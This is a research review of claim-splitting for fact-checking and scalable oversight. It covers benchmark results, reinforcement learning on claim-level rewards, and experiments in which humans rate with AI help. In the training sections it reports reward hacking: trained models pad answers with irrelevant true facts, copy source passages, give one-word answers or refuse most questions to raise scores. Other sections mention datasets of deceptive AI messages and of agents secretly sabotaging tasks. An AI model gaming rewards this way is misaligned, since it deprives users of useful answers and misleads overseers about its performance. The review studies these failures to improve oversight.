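Results from other experiments conflict even on whether splitting claims helps or hurts. Qisheng Hu, Quanyu Long and Wenya Wang studied this conflict in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2025). According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026), Hu, Long and Wang found that the result depends on how a system splits claims and how it matches evidence to each subclaim.

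Akhter and colleagues tested the second factor directly. They took 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators gave each subclaim a verdict and marked the sentences in news reports that justified it. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether the rumours were true or false, leaving out the unresolved ones. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives true and false rumours equal weight.

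| What the model received besides the rumour | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, no splitting | 0.564 |
| Subclaims, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Subclaims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Subclaims with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |

Only the 0.06 gain in the last row is clearly distinguishable from chance. It required people to select the evidence for every subclaim and supply the correct verdict on each, which is most of the work a claim-by-claim checker is supposed to do. When Qwen3-14B supplied the subclaim verdicts itself, it scored about 0.60 with hand-picked evidence and 0.43 with all the evidence repeated, though both scores varied a good deal between runs.

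Even 0.627 is a modest score for a model given labels showing which parts are true. Either the model combined the verdicts badly or the labels on the parts were inconsistent with those on the whole claims. On two other datasets without hand-matched evidence, Akhter and colleagues gave the model subclaims but no verdicts. The score fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on a dataset covering many subjects and barely changed on claims about COVID-19.

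The model saw the whole rumour and all its subclaims together in every condition, so the experiment tests splitting as a way of organising evidence for one judge, but not what happens when a judge sees only part of the material.

Splitting also failed to help with numerical claims. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 produce ten lines of reasoning about each claim, and a second model picked the best. Breaking the claims into yes-or-no subquestions first lowered macro-F1 from 53.2 to 51.8 out of 100. With a majority vote instead of the second model, splitting made almost no difference (46.2 against 46.4).

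Chungkham and colleagues blame subquestions about side issues, which drew the model away from the point of the claim. Most of the drop came from claims that professional fact-checkers had rated as conflicting, with some parts right and others wrong. A list of separate verdicts ought to be most useful for these claims, but their score fell from 40.3 to 35.2.

The best result for splitting comes from Tran and colleagues. They used Qwen3-8B to split the claims and a further-trained version of the same model to judge them. They instructed the model to keep every name and number when splitting, along with phrases such as "the minister said". For comparison, they also split the claims with *FActScore*'s instructions. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

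| Claims | Not split | Split by *CREDENCE* | Split by *FActScore*'s instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (encyclopedic) | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| PubHealth (public health) | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |

An example from SciFact suggests how splitting can help. Two claims about a gene variant both correctly describe two of its effects in nerve cells, but one adds that the variant delays the degeneration of certain neurons, and the other that the variant causes this degeneration. When the checker judged each claim whole, it accepted both, perhaps because the evidence for the shared parts outweighed the rest. When it judged the last part separately, it rejected the false version.

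Part of the large gain on SciFact may come from splitting making the checker more likely to answer "false". Tran and colleagues describe their combining rule in two incompatible ways, once as a majority vote and once as a rule under which any refuted part refutes the claim. Under the second rule, each extra part is another chance for the claim to be refuted. In SciFact, 124 of the 188 claims are false, so a checker that always answered "false" would score 66%, compared with 54% for the checker without splitting. A greater tendency to reject claims cannot explain all of the rise to 79.9%. On the four datasets where Tran and colleagues report the comparison, splitting by *FActScore*'s instructions made the checker worse at ranking true claims above false ones, even where it gave more correct verdicts.

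The table also shows that how claims are split matters, since scores on CovidFact differ by 22 points between the two sets of instructions. Tran and colleagues found that *FActScore*'s instructions tended to split claims too finely and lose details. In one case "1,000 years" lost its "1,000", and in another a report that some people said they thought something became a statement that they believed it.

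In these experiments, splitting contributes only a little to accuracy, and not reliably. But nearly all of them start from a single sentence or short claim, after the long text has already been split into sentences, and test whether splitting it further helps. The exception is George and Stuhlmüller's test, which used short summaries. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on the comparison that matters most for factored evaluation, between judging a long text all at once and judging it piece by piece.

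### What the outside record adds

Well-targeted searches had a much larger effect than splitting in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their basic checker ran one search per sentence and reached the 55% balanced accuracy mentioned above. Doubling the number of search results lowered this to 54%, and reading passages from full web pages lowered it to 51%, probably because the extra text was mostly irrelevant. They then had the checker identify the parts of a sentence that it could not settle, rewrite those parts as fuller claims and search again for each. Balanced accuracy rose to 70%, and the share of unsupported sentences that it detected rose from 16% to 52%.

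Splitting contributes to that gain because it gives the checker specific claims to look up. *MiniCheck* also notes that a checker may need atomic claims to find the evidence, even if it does not need them to judge whether the evidence supports a sentence. For example, one search for a sentence about a chemist's birthplace, doctorate and medal may return pages about only one of the three.

Few sentences need even this. Wang and colleagues draw a diagram of each sentence, showing how the people, places and things in it are linked. If the diagram is in one piece and has no long chains, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks each link, still using the full sentence as context. With this filter, the share of sentences needing a second search fell from 59% to 21%, and balanced accuracy rose slightly to 71.3%.

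Bouchard and colleagues tested methods that check claims without consulting a source. They ask the model the same question ten more times and score each claim by how consistently the new answers support it, on the theory that invented claims vary more between answers than accurate ones. They used Wikipedia only afterwards, to establish which claims were true.

The best method scored a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one 67% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and subject, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims raised the share of true claims in its biographies from 72% to about 90%. However, a false claim that the model repeats every time will still pass.

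Smaller units did give better results here, since no method exceeded 72% on whole sentences. This is partly because a sentence that mixes true and false claims is harder to score. But splitting too finely made one method less reliable. It turned each claim into a question, asked the model that question several times and compared the answers. From the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, it might produce "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give a different correct answer each time. The original sentence listed all five professions, so a question based on it would have had one right answer.

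### Accuracy without amplification

When a reliable record exists, these benchmarks can show how often a checker agrees with people who read that record carefully. They are poorly suited to showing amplification because of how researchers build them.

The first obstacle is that people produced most of the labels by reading the evidence themselves, so somebody could already judge the claims without a claim-by-claim checker. The checker may save a great deal of time and money, as SAFE did, but its benchmark score doesn't improve when it is right and the labellers are wrong. Wei and colleagues got around this for 100 claims by judging the disagreements separately, which again required someone able to judge them.

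The checkers were also seldom weaker than the systems they checked, although a test of amplification requires them to be. For example, GPT-4 judged summaries by ChatGPT, Claude 2 and GPT-4 itself.

One observation by George and Stuhlmüller points towards amplification. Many of the errors that GPT-4 flagged were slight exaggerations of a paper's findings, or suggestions of a link between two separate results. They write that they would probably have missed these without GPT-4's explanations. But they did not have anyone look for the errors unaided, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. Experiments that give AI help to only some human raters make that comparison directly.

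The small model that *MiniCheck* is named after is the closest example in these benchmarks of a weak judge overseeing strong writers. It has 770 million parameters, far fewer than many of the systems whose sentences it checked. It scored 74.7%, almost level with GPT-4, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. It relied on being given the right document and on training examples written by GPT-4, which taught it to check several facts in a sentence at once. Its score fell to 73.3% when the researchers split the sentences into separate claims.

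## Training experiments: what happens when claim scores become the reward

Benchmark texts usually come from models not trained against the checker. If the checker wrongly accepts a kind of bad answer that these models almost never write, the flaw will barely affect its benchmark score, but training a model on the checker's verdicts can make such answers common. Robustness is therefore harder to achieve than accuracy on a fixed set of texts.

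### The incentive to say less

Factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct, can favor a short answer over a more informative one. Suppose a model can write ten claims about a person, nine of them correct, or only the three it is surest of, all correct. The long answer scores 90% and the short one 100%, although the long one contains three times as many correct facts.

More generally, if S of a text's T claims are supported, adding a claim with probability p of being supported raises the expected score only if

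(S + p) ÷ (T + 1) > S ÷ T, which simplifies to p > S ÷ T.

A model whose answers are 90% accurate therefore scores higher on average if it leaves out claims that are only 85% likely to be right. A conjunctive reward, which is given only when every claim is right, also favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with three claims gets the reward 73% of the time and an answer with ten claims gets it 35% of the time.

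### Preference training in 2023

The first results were encouraging. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a language model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and several answers to questions about 150 medical conditions. They scored each text with *FActScore*'s procedure and paired texts written for the same prompt. They then used direct preference optimization to train models to prefer the higher-scoring text in each pair.

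The trained models were tested on new people and medical conditions. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 70.1% to 89.5%, and the average number of correct claims rose from 12 to 17. In medical answers, the share rose from 63.5% to 78.3%. Human checkers also found a large gain in biographies by the older Llama 1, from 58% to 85%, so the models had not merely learned to exploit the automated checker's errors.

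The model that judged the claims was also a small Llama, with access to Wikipedia. The experiment therefore comes closer than most to using a judge no stronger than the system it trains, although the larger GPT-3.5 extracted the claims. However, Tian and colleagues collected and scored all the texts before training began, which limited how far training could expose flaws in the checker. They did notice that the new biographies were less conversational and that one example gave accurate facts out of chronological order, changes the score doesn't measure.

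### Online training and the relevance term

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers at each step, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each step uses the updated model, so training can lead to answers that the original model would hardly ever have written.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) applied this method to long factual answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Their checker was VeriScore, which extracts claims and looks them up with Google. They cut the time to check an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds so that the checker could run during training.

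Training experiments show that a model trained only for factual accuracy can learn to write much shorter answers. If detail is rewarded as well, a model can add correct facts about something else. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Their full reward has a term for each problem:

reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W.

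The first term is precision with one added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. This also reverses the ranking in the earlier example, since 9/11 (0.82) is higher than 3/4 (0.75). The correction weakens as answers get longer, and 27 correct claims out of 30 (0.87) still score below 10 out of 10 (0.91). The second term rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

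Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 3,000 example answers, then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 questions. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
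| Claim score alone | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Claim score and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Claim score and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three terms | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate, though it would have looked like a clear success if judged only by its claims. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

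Adding the relevance term to the claim score raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by 1.6 points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose this version, which gives no weight to detail, as their main model, so the fix took only one added term. They used different models to judge relevance in training and in the final test, which makes it less likely that the trained model had merely learned to score well with one judge, but no people rated the answers.

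### Rewards that check the answer whole

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a factual reward that judges the answer as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model the complete answer and relevant web passages. The reward was 1 if the model found no contradiction between them and 0 otherwise. They compared this reward with VeriScore on two smaller Qwen3 models.

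Training the 8-billion-parameter model with VeriScore as the reward cut the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, and training with the whole-answer check cut it to 37.5%. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges overall quality, the score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore but only to 53.9 with the whole-answer check. After training on the whole-answer check, biographies contained 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but almost as many correct ones (8.6 instead of 8.8). The whole-answer check also ran two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

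This comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting answers into claims, because the rewards also differ in other ways. VeriScore gives partial credit and requires evidence for each claim, whereas the whole-answer check gives no partial credit and only looks for contradictions. Other variants did worse. When the checker rated the whole answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the checker's preference for certain styles. Converting VeriScore to pass or fail with a 50% threshold still reduced quality. Training on the whole-answer check could fail too, producing very short answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak.

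Other researchers have added safeguards to claim scores from the start. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward only if every claim is supported and subtracts penalties related to format and information density. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general quality score and a length penalty to its factual reward.

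Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found less difference between the two kinds of reward in an outside comparison, *Only Say What You Know*. They trained several models with each reward and scored them on a combination of precision and the number of supported claims. The score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with VeriScore and to 68.1 with the whole-answer check. Neither reward changed the scores of the two smaller Qwen3 models by more than a point. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large gains on models of the same family and sizes, but those gains were reductions in the share of false claims, which doesn't reflect how many correct claims an answer contains.

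Luo and colleagues got better results by using claim checks to label training examples. They marked each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 remove from the answer the content that depended on unreliable steps, and trained the model to imitate the result. Llama 3.1 then scored 71.8. This method may be harder to exploit because the model is trained to imitate fixed examples, not to maximize a score.

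### Omission and copying

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show more precisely what a factual reward leaves out. For each question, they listed the key points an answer should contain, so that they could measure whether answers included them. They then trained models with several different rewards, keeping everything else the same.

One reward was given only to answers with no unsupported sentences. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with it, the share of its answers that were fully supported rose from 21% to 41%. However, its coverage of the key points fell from 0.46 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of factual sentences per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7. For an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, coverage fell from 0.36 to 0.16.

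Adding terms for detail and relevance, modelled on those of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, helped only partly, and the DeepSeek model's coverage was still 0.22. A reward that combined factual support, the key points and a small relevance term raised both support and coverage above their starting levels on both models. It also improved the models' creative writing, which the key-point lists did not cover. But the key points could not replace the factual check, because the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3 fell to 10% when they were the whole reward.

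A model can also get a high score by copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages supported, and a copied sentence almost always counts as supported. Training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model raised the reward from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the copied share of its text rose from 39% to 73% and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. Its score on a test of whether answers contained the expected information fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

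The usual defences limited copying, but the model took another shortcut and refused more questions. With a penalty for drifting from the original model, copying stayed at its old level, but refusals rose from 6% to 15%. A penalty for copying led the model to refuse 65% of the questions.

Pham and colleagues then changed the reward for individual sentences. A sentence earned credit only if the model had not copied it, it said more than the question already implied, and the passages supported it. Training also compared sentences with one another, so a copied sentence gained nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, the sentences that models wrote themselves typically had a 38% lower error rate, and there were 46% more supported ones. Two AI judges rated the complete answers about as good as the original model's.

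This result is evidence against the idea that only judging the whole answer can fix a claim score. But Pham and colleagues had to identify copying and empty sentences as problems before they could write tests for them. Better checking alone may not be enough either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, for answers graded on lists of criteria, a more accurate checker reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

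### Five methods on the same model

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reproduced five published methods for making models more factual. Three of them, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, score the claims in long answers. Amatya, Setty and colleagues first tried each method in its original setup, and none of the published results held up in full. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with all five and compared the results with the untrained model.

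No method gave a substantial improvement. The highest precision on biographies came from a model that had learned to give one-word answers, averaging 0.4 supported claims each. The only other significant gain in factual accuracy came from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, which raised a combined measure of precision and recall, counting only relevant claims, from 0.325 to 0.342 on biographies.

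These results do not refute the original experiment. Amatya and colleagues trained for about a tenth as many steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The reward barely rose during training, so the model had hardly begun to learn from it. They also ran each method only once.

Their analysis of the reward is more informative. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him, then gave general facts about garden designers. The claim term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. They had trained this model without the relevance term, but that term could have added at most 0.1 to the reward for a better answer.

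About two-fifths of each method's long answers contained irrelevant true claims of this kind, which were also common before training. Removing them lowered precision on biographies from 35% to 28% for the untrained model, and from 34% to 30% for the model trained with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward. The reward therefore fails to discourage padding, but this short training run does not show that it made padding more common.

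Refusals can also distort a score. One published model's accuracy on 500 short factual questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, counting only the questions it tried to answer. Amatya and colleagues found that the share of questions it declined had risen from 10% to 93%, and that its correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. Checking the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered measured precision by about 20 points for every method that gave long answers, which makes differences of a few points between methods hard to interpret.

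### How much of the work the claim score did

Most of the successful repairs restored some judgement of the whole answer. The relevance term compares complete answers, and a list of key points sets out what a complete answer should contain. The claim score did not include this information, so training raised the score in ways that a judgement of the whole answer would have penalised.

Claim scores don't measure whether a response as a whole answers the question, but for factual questions this is easy to judge. Anyone can see that an essay on immigration law is a poor answer to a question about Leon Wildes, and the relevance judge that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used in training was just the original 8-billion-parameter model. Relying on a judgement of the whole is a more serious problem for the work factored evaluation is meant for, which nobody can reliably judge as a whole. Readers may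 still be able to judge some properties of such work, such as whether a research report answers the right question, even if they can't tell whether its conclusions are true.

Claim scores seem to have produced most of the improvement in factual accuracy, even though the reward needed one or two added terms. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment, the claim score alone raised precision by almost 25 points, and adding the relevance term reduced that gain slightly. A general rating of quality is not a substitute for the claim score. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the larger of their two models only on a judge's rating of overall quality, its share of false claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

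But those gains could come from checking answers against outside evidence, whether or not the checker splits the answers into claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues' whole-answer check reduced false claims more than VeriScore did, and Luo and colleagues found the two rewards about equally effective. The experiments support using outside evidence as part of the reward, but they do not show that splitting answers into claims causes the gains.

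## Experiments with human raters: AI help on fact-checking and on other tasks

The training experiments provide little evidence about amplification because software produced almost all the verdicts. Rishub Jain and colleagues tested amplification on fact-checking by giving AI help to some human raters and not to others. In 2026, two more projects led by Jain tried similar methods on other tasks.

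### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. The study's AI checker searched the web for each claim in a sentence and passed the sentence only if it judged every claim accurate. The researchers ran the checker 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

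The human raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and were not selected for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web but had no AI help. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, a typical rater on 75.1%, and the majority vote of several raters on 80.6%.

Despite those averages, people could still add something, because the AI was much less accurate when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest was 89.3% accurate overall, better than either alone. The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the cases and got about 30 more of them right than the AI did. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cut-off because it worked best on these same sentences, which inflates the result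 a little, although many other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone.

Sending each case to whichever of the person or the AI is more likely to be right avoids a common problem with human-AI teams. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of 106 experiments in which such teams did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when it was better. Malone, who co-wrote the review, told MIT Sloan that people who are better than an AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. Routing by confidence picks out the sentences on which people are better than the AI.

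### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the very sentences it was unsure about. They divided a pool of raters into ten separate groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output:

- the search results
- quotations that the AI had selected from them as evidence
- a list of the claims in the sentence, with the AI's reasoning about each
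- the AI's verdicts
- its confidence
- two opposing cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

Only one display clearly improved accuracy. Raters who saw just the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group. In a single comparison, chance would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time, but Jain and colleagues made nine comparisons, so the result is less certain than it looks.

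The results are more informative when split by whether the AI had judged the sentence correctly. Raters who over-rely on the AI follow it when it is wrong, so their accuracy drops on the sentences it misjudged. Quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and left it roughly unchanged where the AI was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided). Raters who also saw the claims, reasoning and verdicts reached 86% where the AI was right. Their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies about 45% where the AI was wrong, a drop about as large as their gain where it was right.

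Raters can adopt a verdict without checking the sentence themselves, whereas they still have to read a quotation and compare it with the sentence. The verdicts on these sentences were wrong about two times in five. Jain and colleagues point out that a quotation may be accurate and relevant even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Raters did not clearly over-rely on the verdict alone, but they did when it came with either the confidence score or the reasoning, perhaps because each made it more persuasive. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not eliminate this over-reliance. The two opposing cases neither helped nor misled raters, who may have ignored so much text.

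The display that split the sentence into claims and gave a verdict on each was therefore among the most misleading, while the one that worked omitted the list of claims. Splitting may well have helped the AI find good quotations, but it was outside evidence that helped the raters, as in the benchmark and training experiments.

### The effect of practice

To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues ran the quotation display again and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

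Some of that improvement may be due to practice. In a later round, experienced raters with no AI help were individually right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, close to the 75.1% that individuals had reached with quotations in the run that reached 91.3%. Routing still beat the AI alone in that round, but the quotations no longer made a measurable difference: accuracy was 90.3% when the raters worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw quotations. The full display, with verdicts and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

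The gain from routing is the firmer result because it appeared with both novice and experienced raters. The gain from AI help appeared only while people were still learning the task, so it is limited evidence about amplification, which is meant to help judges with tasks that remain too hard for them however much they practise.

### Splitting other tasks for human raters

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on questions from a much wider range of sources, including science exams, long stories, logic puzzles, web searches and transcripts of possibly deceptive AI assistants. Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On the deception transcripts, the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence did not help identify its errors.

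They also tested splitting questions between the AI and people. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks and answered them, people answered the subtasks where its confidence was low, and the model combined everything into a final answer. On the 122 test questions where the model had been least confident, the final answer was right 29.5% of the time, compared with 35.2% for a majority of unaided raters.

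The average combines very different results across tasks, though each task had very few questions. On 20 questions that required web searches, splitting questions into subtasks reached 55% accuracy, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI alone. On questions about long stories, splitting raised accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people can hardly have caused the gain, since they received only 0.5% of the subtasks and the AI alone also scored 62.5%.

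On 17 deception transcripts, the majority verdict of unaided raters was right nine times, and the splitting method was never right. The model had split the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, into subtasks, none of which was to check whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, redesigned the method to prevent this and tested it on a larger scale, with 416 raters and 3,957 items from eight datasets. Two of the datasets are factual. CulturalBench has questions about customs around the world, and FACTS has questions that call for web searches. In other datasets, raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether an AI agent had secretly sabotaged its task, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The remaining items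 were questions about reasoning and about fair treatment of different groups.

The new procedure starts by having the model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, state the overall objective. It then works as follows:

1. The model divides the task into subtasks and explains how each bears on the objective.
2. It answers each subtask several times and takes the share of answers that agree as its confidence.
3. The rater sees the confident answers already filled in, can edit them, and answers the remaining subtasks.
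4. The model either splits unresolved subtasks further or combines the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

With this help, the majority answer of three raters was right on 64.5% of items, up from 62.5% without help. Where Gemini's own answer was wrong, however, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Where Gemini was right, it rose by 11.5 points. Gemini was right on about 63.4% of the items, so the overall figures break down as

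without help: 0.634 × 0.778 + 0.366 × 0.362 ≈ 0.63,

with subtasks: 0.634 × 0.893 + 0.366 × 0.218 ≈ 0.65.

In each line, the first product is the share of items that both Gemini and the raters got right. The second is the share that the raters got right and Gemini got wrong, which are the only items on which people can correct the AI. This second share fell from about 13% of all items to 8%, or from roughly 520 items to 315.

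These results follow a similar pattern to those of the fact-checking study. The fact-checking rows cover only the 280 doubtful sentences and give the accuracy of individual raters, so the changes in accuracy within each study are more comparable than the accuracy levels.

| Task and help | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, no help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
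| Fact-checking, search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Fact-checking, with claims, reasoning and verdicts added | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Eight datasets, no help | about 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Eight datasets, subtasks | about 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Shi and colleagues also tested a simpler form of help, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with reasons. They shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from deferring to its top answer. Overall accuracy fell to 61.7%, and when Sonnet's own answer was wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one.

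### Why routing added so little

People and AI made different mistakes, so a good router could have raised accuracy a lot. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items. A perfect router, which picked the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the unaided raters had it, would have been right on 78.0%. People also complemented each model better than a second model did. The correlation between human and model results was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

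Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and rater-model pairing. For each, they kept the routing rule that did best on the test items. Even with that hindsight, routing averaged 0.3 points below the raters or the model alone, whichever was better. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

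The exceptions bear on whether facts are a special case. When the researchers paired Sonnet with unaided raters, the only clear gains over Sonnet alone were on the two factual datasets. Routing raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2% on FACTS and from 72.8% to 74.3% on CulturalBench, and it also beat the raters alone on both. With Gemini, however, routing raised accuracy on FACTS by less than half a point, from 89.2%, and did worse than the raters alone on CulturalBench.

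### The task or the kind of help

AI help does not simply work for facts and fail for other judgements. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, splitting did not reliably help with facts either. On the test items, it lowered accuracy on FACTS from 80.4% to 76.7% and raised it on CulturalBench from 71.0% to 72.8%.

One likely reason is that the AI assistants could not search the web, although the models could when the researchers measured the models' own accuracy on these two datasets. The list of possible answers lowered accuracy far more on FACTS, to 53.3%. In the earlier study, the benefit to people came from search results and quotations, a kind of help that Shi and colleagues did not test.

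Some factual questions are also hard to split into subtasks. One item asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish musician and 60 years after a certain Danish producer, without naming any of them. One of three unaided raters found the answer, Nicolas Winding Refn. With subtasks, each rater started from a different filled-in fact, such as a producer born in 1863, and each arrived at a different wrong director. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters did not see it. A rater can't answer a subtask about the producer without knowing the director, whereas a checker can look up a claim in a finished biography directly. These raters also had to find an answer, while the fact-checking raters checked one that had already been given.

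The filled-in answers could also explain the over-reliance. On CulturalBench, Gemini answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater to answer. The method was meant to direct raters to the doubtful parts, but they mostly reviewed the model's conclusions. This is similar to how fact-checkers used the claim-by-claim display that misled them, so the cause could be the display rather than the subject.

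In one example, raters had to predict which of two replies a user preferred. In every subtask it filled in about which reply was better, the model favoured the second. All three raters who had this help chose the second reply, whereas all three unaided raters correctly chose the first. The subtasks looked like separate pieces of evidence but repeated the model's one opinion. The problem is the same as with checkers who make the same mistakes, except that here the mistakes all came from one model and the raters adopted them.

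The largest improvements fit this explanation. Splitting raised accuracy by more than five points on the fair-treatment, reasoning and sabotage datasets. On the test items from each, assisted raters scored within about a point of Gemini. On fair treatment, their accuracy rose from 37.9% to 72.4%, the same as Gemini's. Adopting an AI's answers helps when the AI is more accurate than the rater, but it gives the rater no way to catch the AI's mistakes.

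The comparison between assisted and unassisted raters also has weaknesses. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. For one dataset, only 11 people supplied all the unassisted ratings. Small processing errors could also matter. The researchers found that their software had discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings on CulturalBench because of how people typed their answers, which had created most of the apparent benefit of splitting there. They corrected this before computing the final results, but a two-point difference in overall accuracy is still fragile. The 14-point drop where Gemini was wrong is harder to attribute to such problems, especially as the other form of help produced a similar drop.

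The correct answers are less certain outside the factual datasets too. In the task about preferred replies, raters did not see earlier parts of the conversation, so some of their disagreements with the original user's choice may reflect missing context rather than poor judgement.

Recchia and colleagues ran a cleaner test of splitting, with random assignment and web access. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of narrower questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the list included questions about the exact meaning of individual words.

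Participants with the list of questions were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Both groups would have scored slightly higher by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Experts judged that for each wrong answer, at least one of the listed questions was likely to point a non-expert in the right direction, but often fewer than half of the questions were. Someone who can't tell which questions matter may spend their time confirming details that the AI got right.

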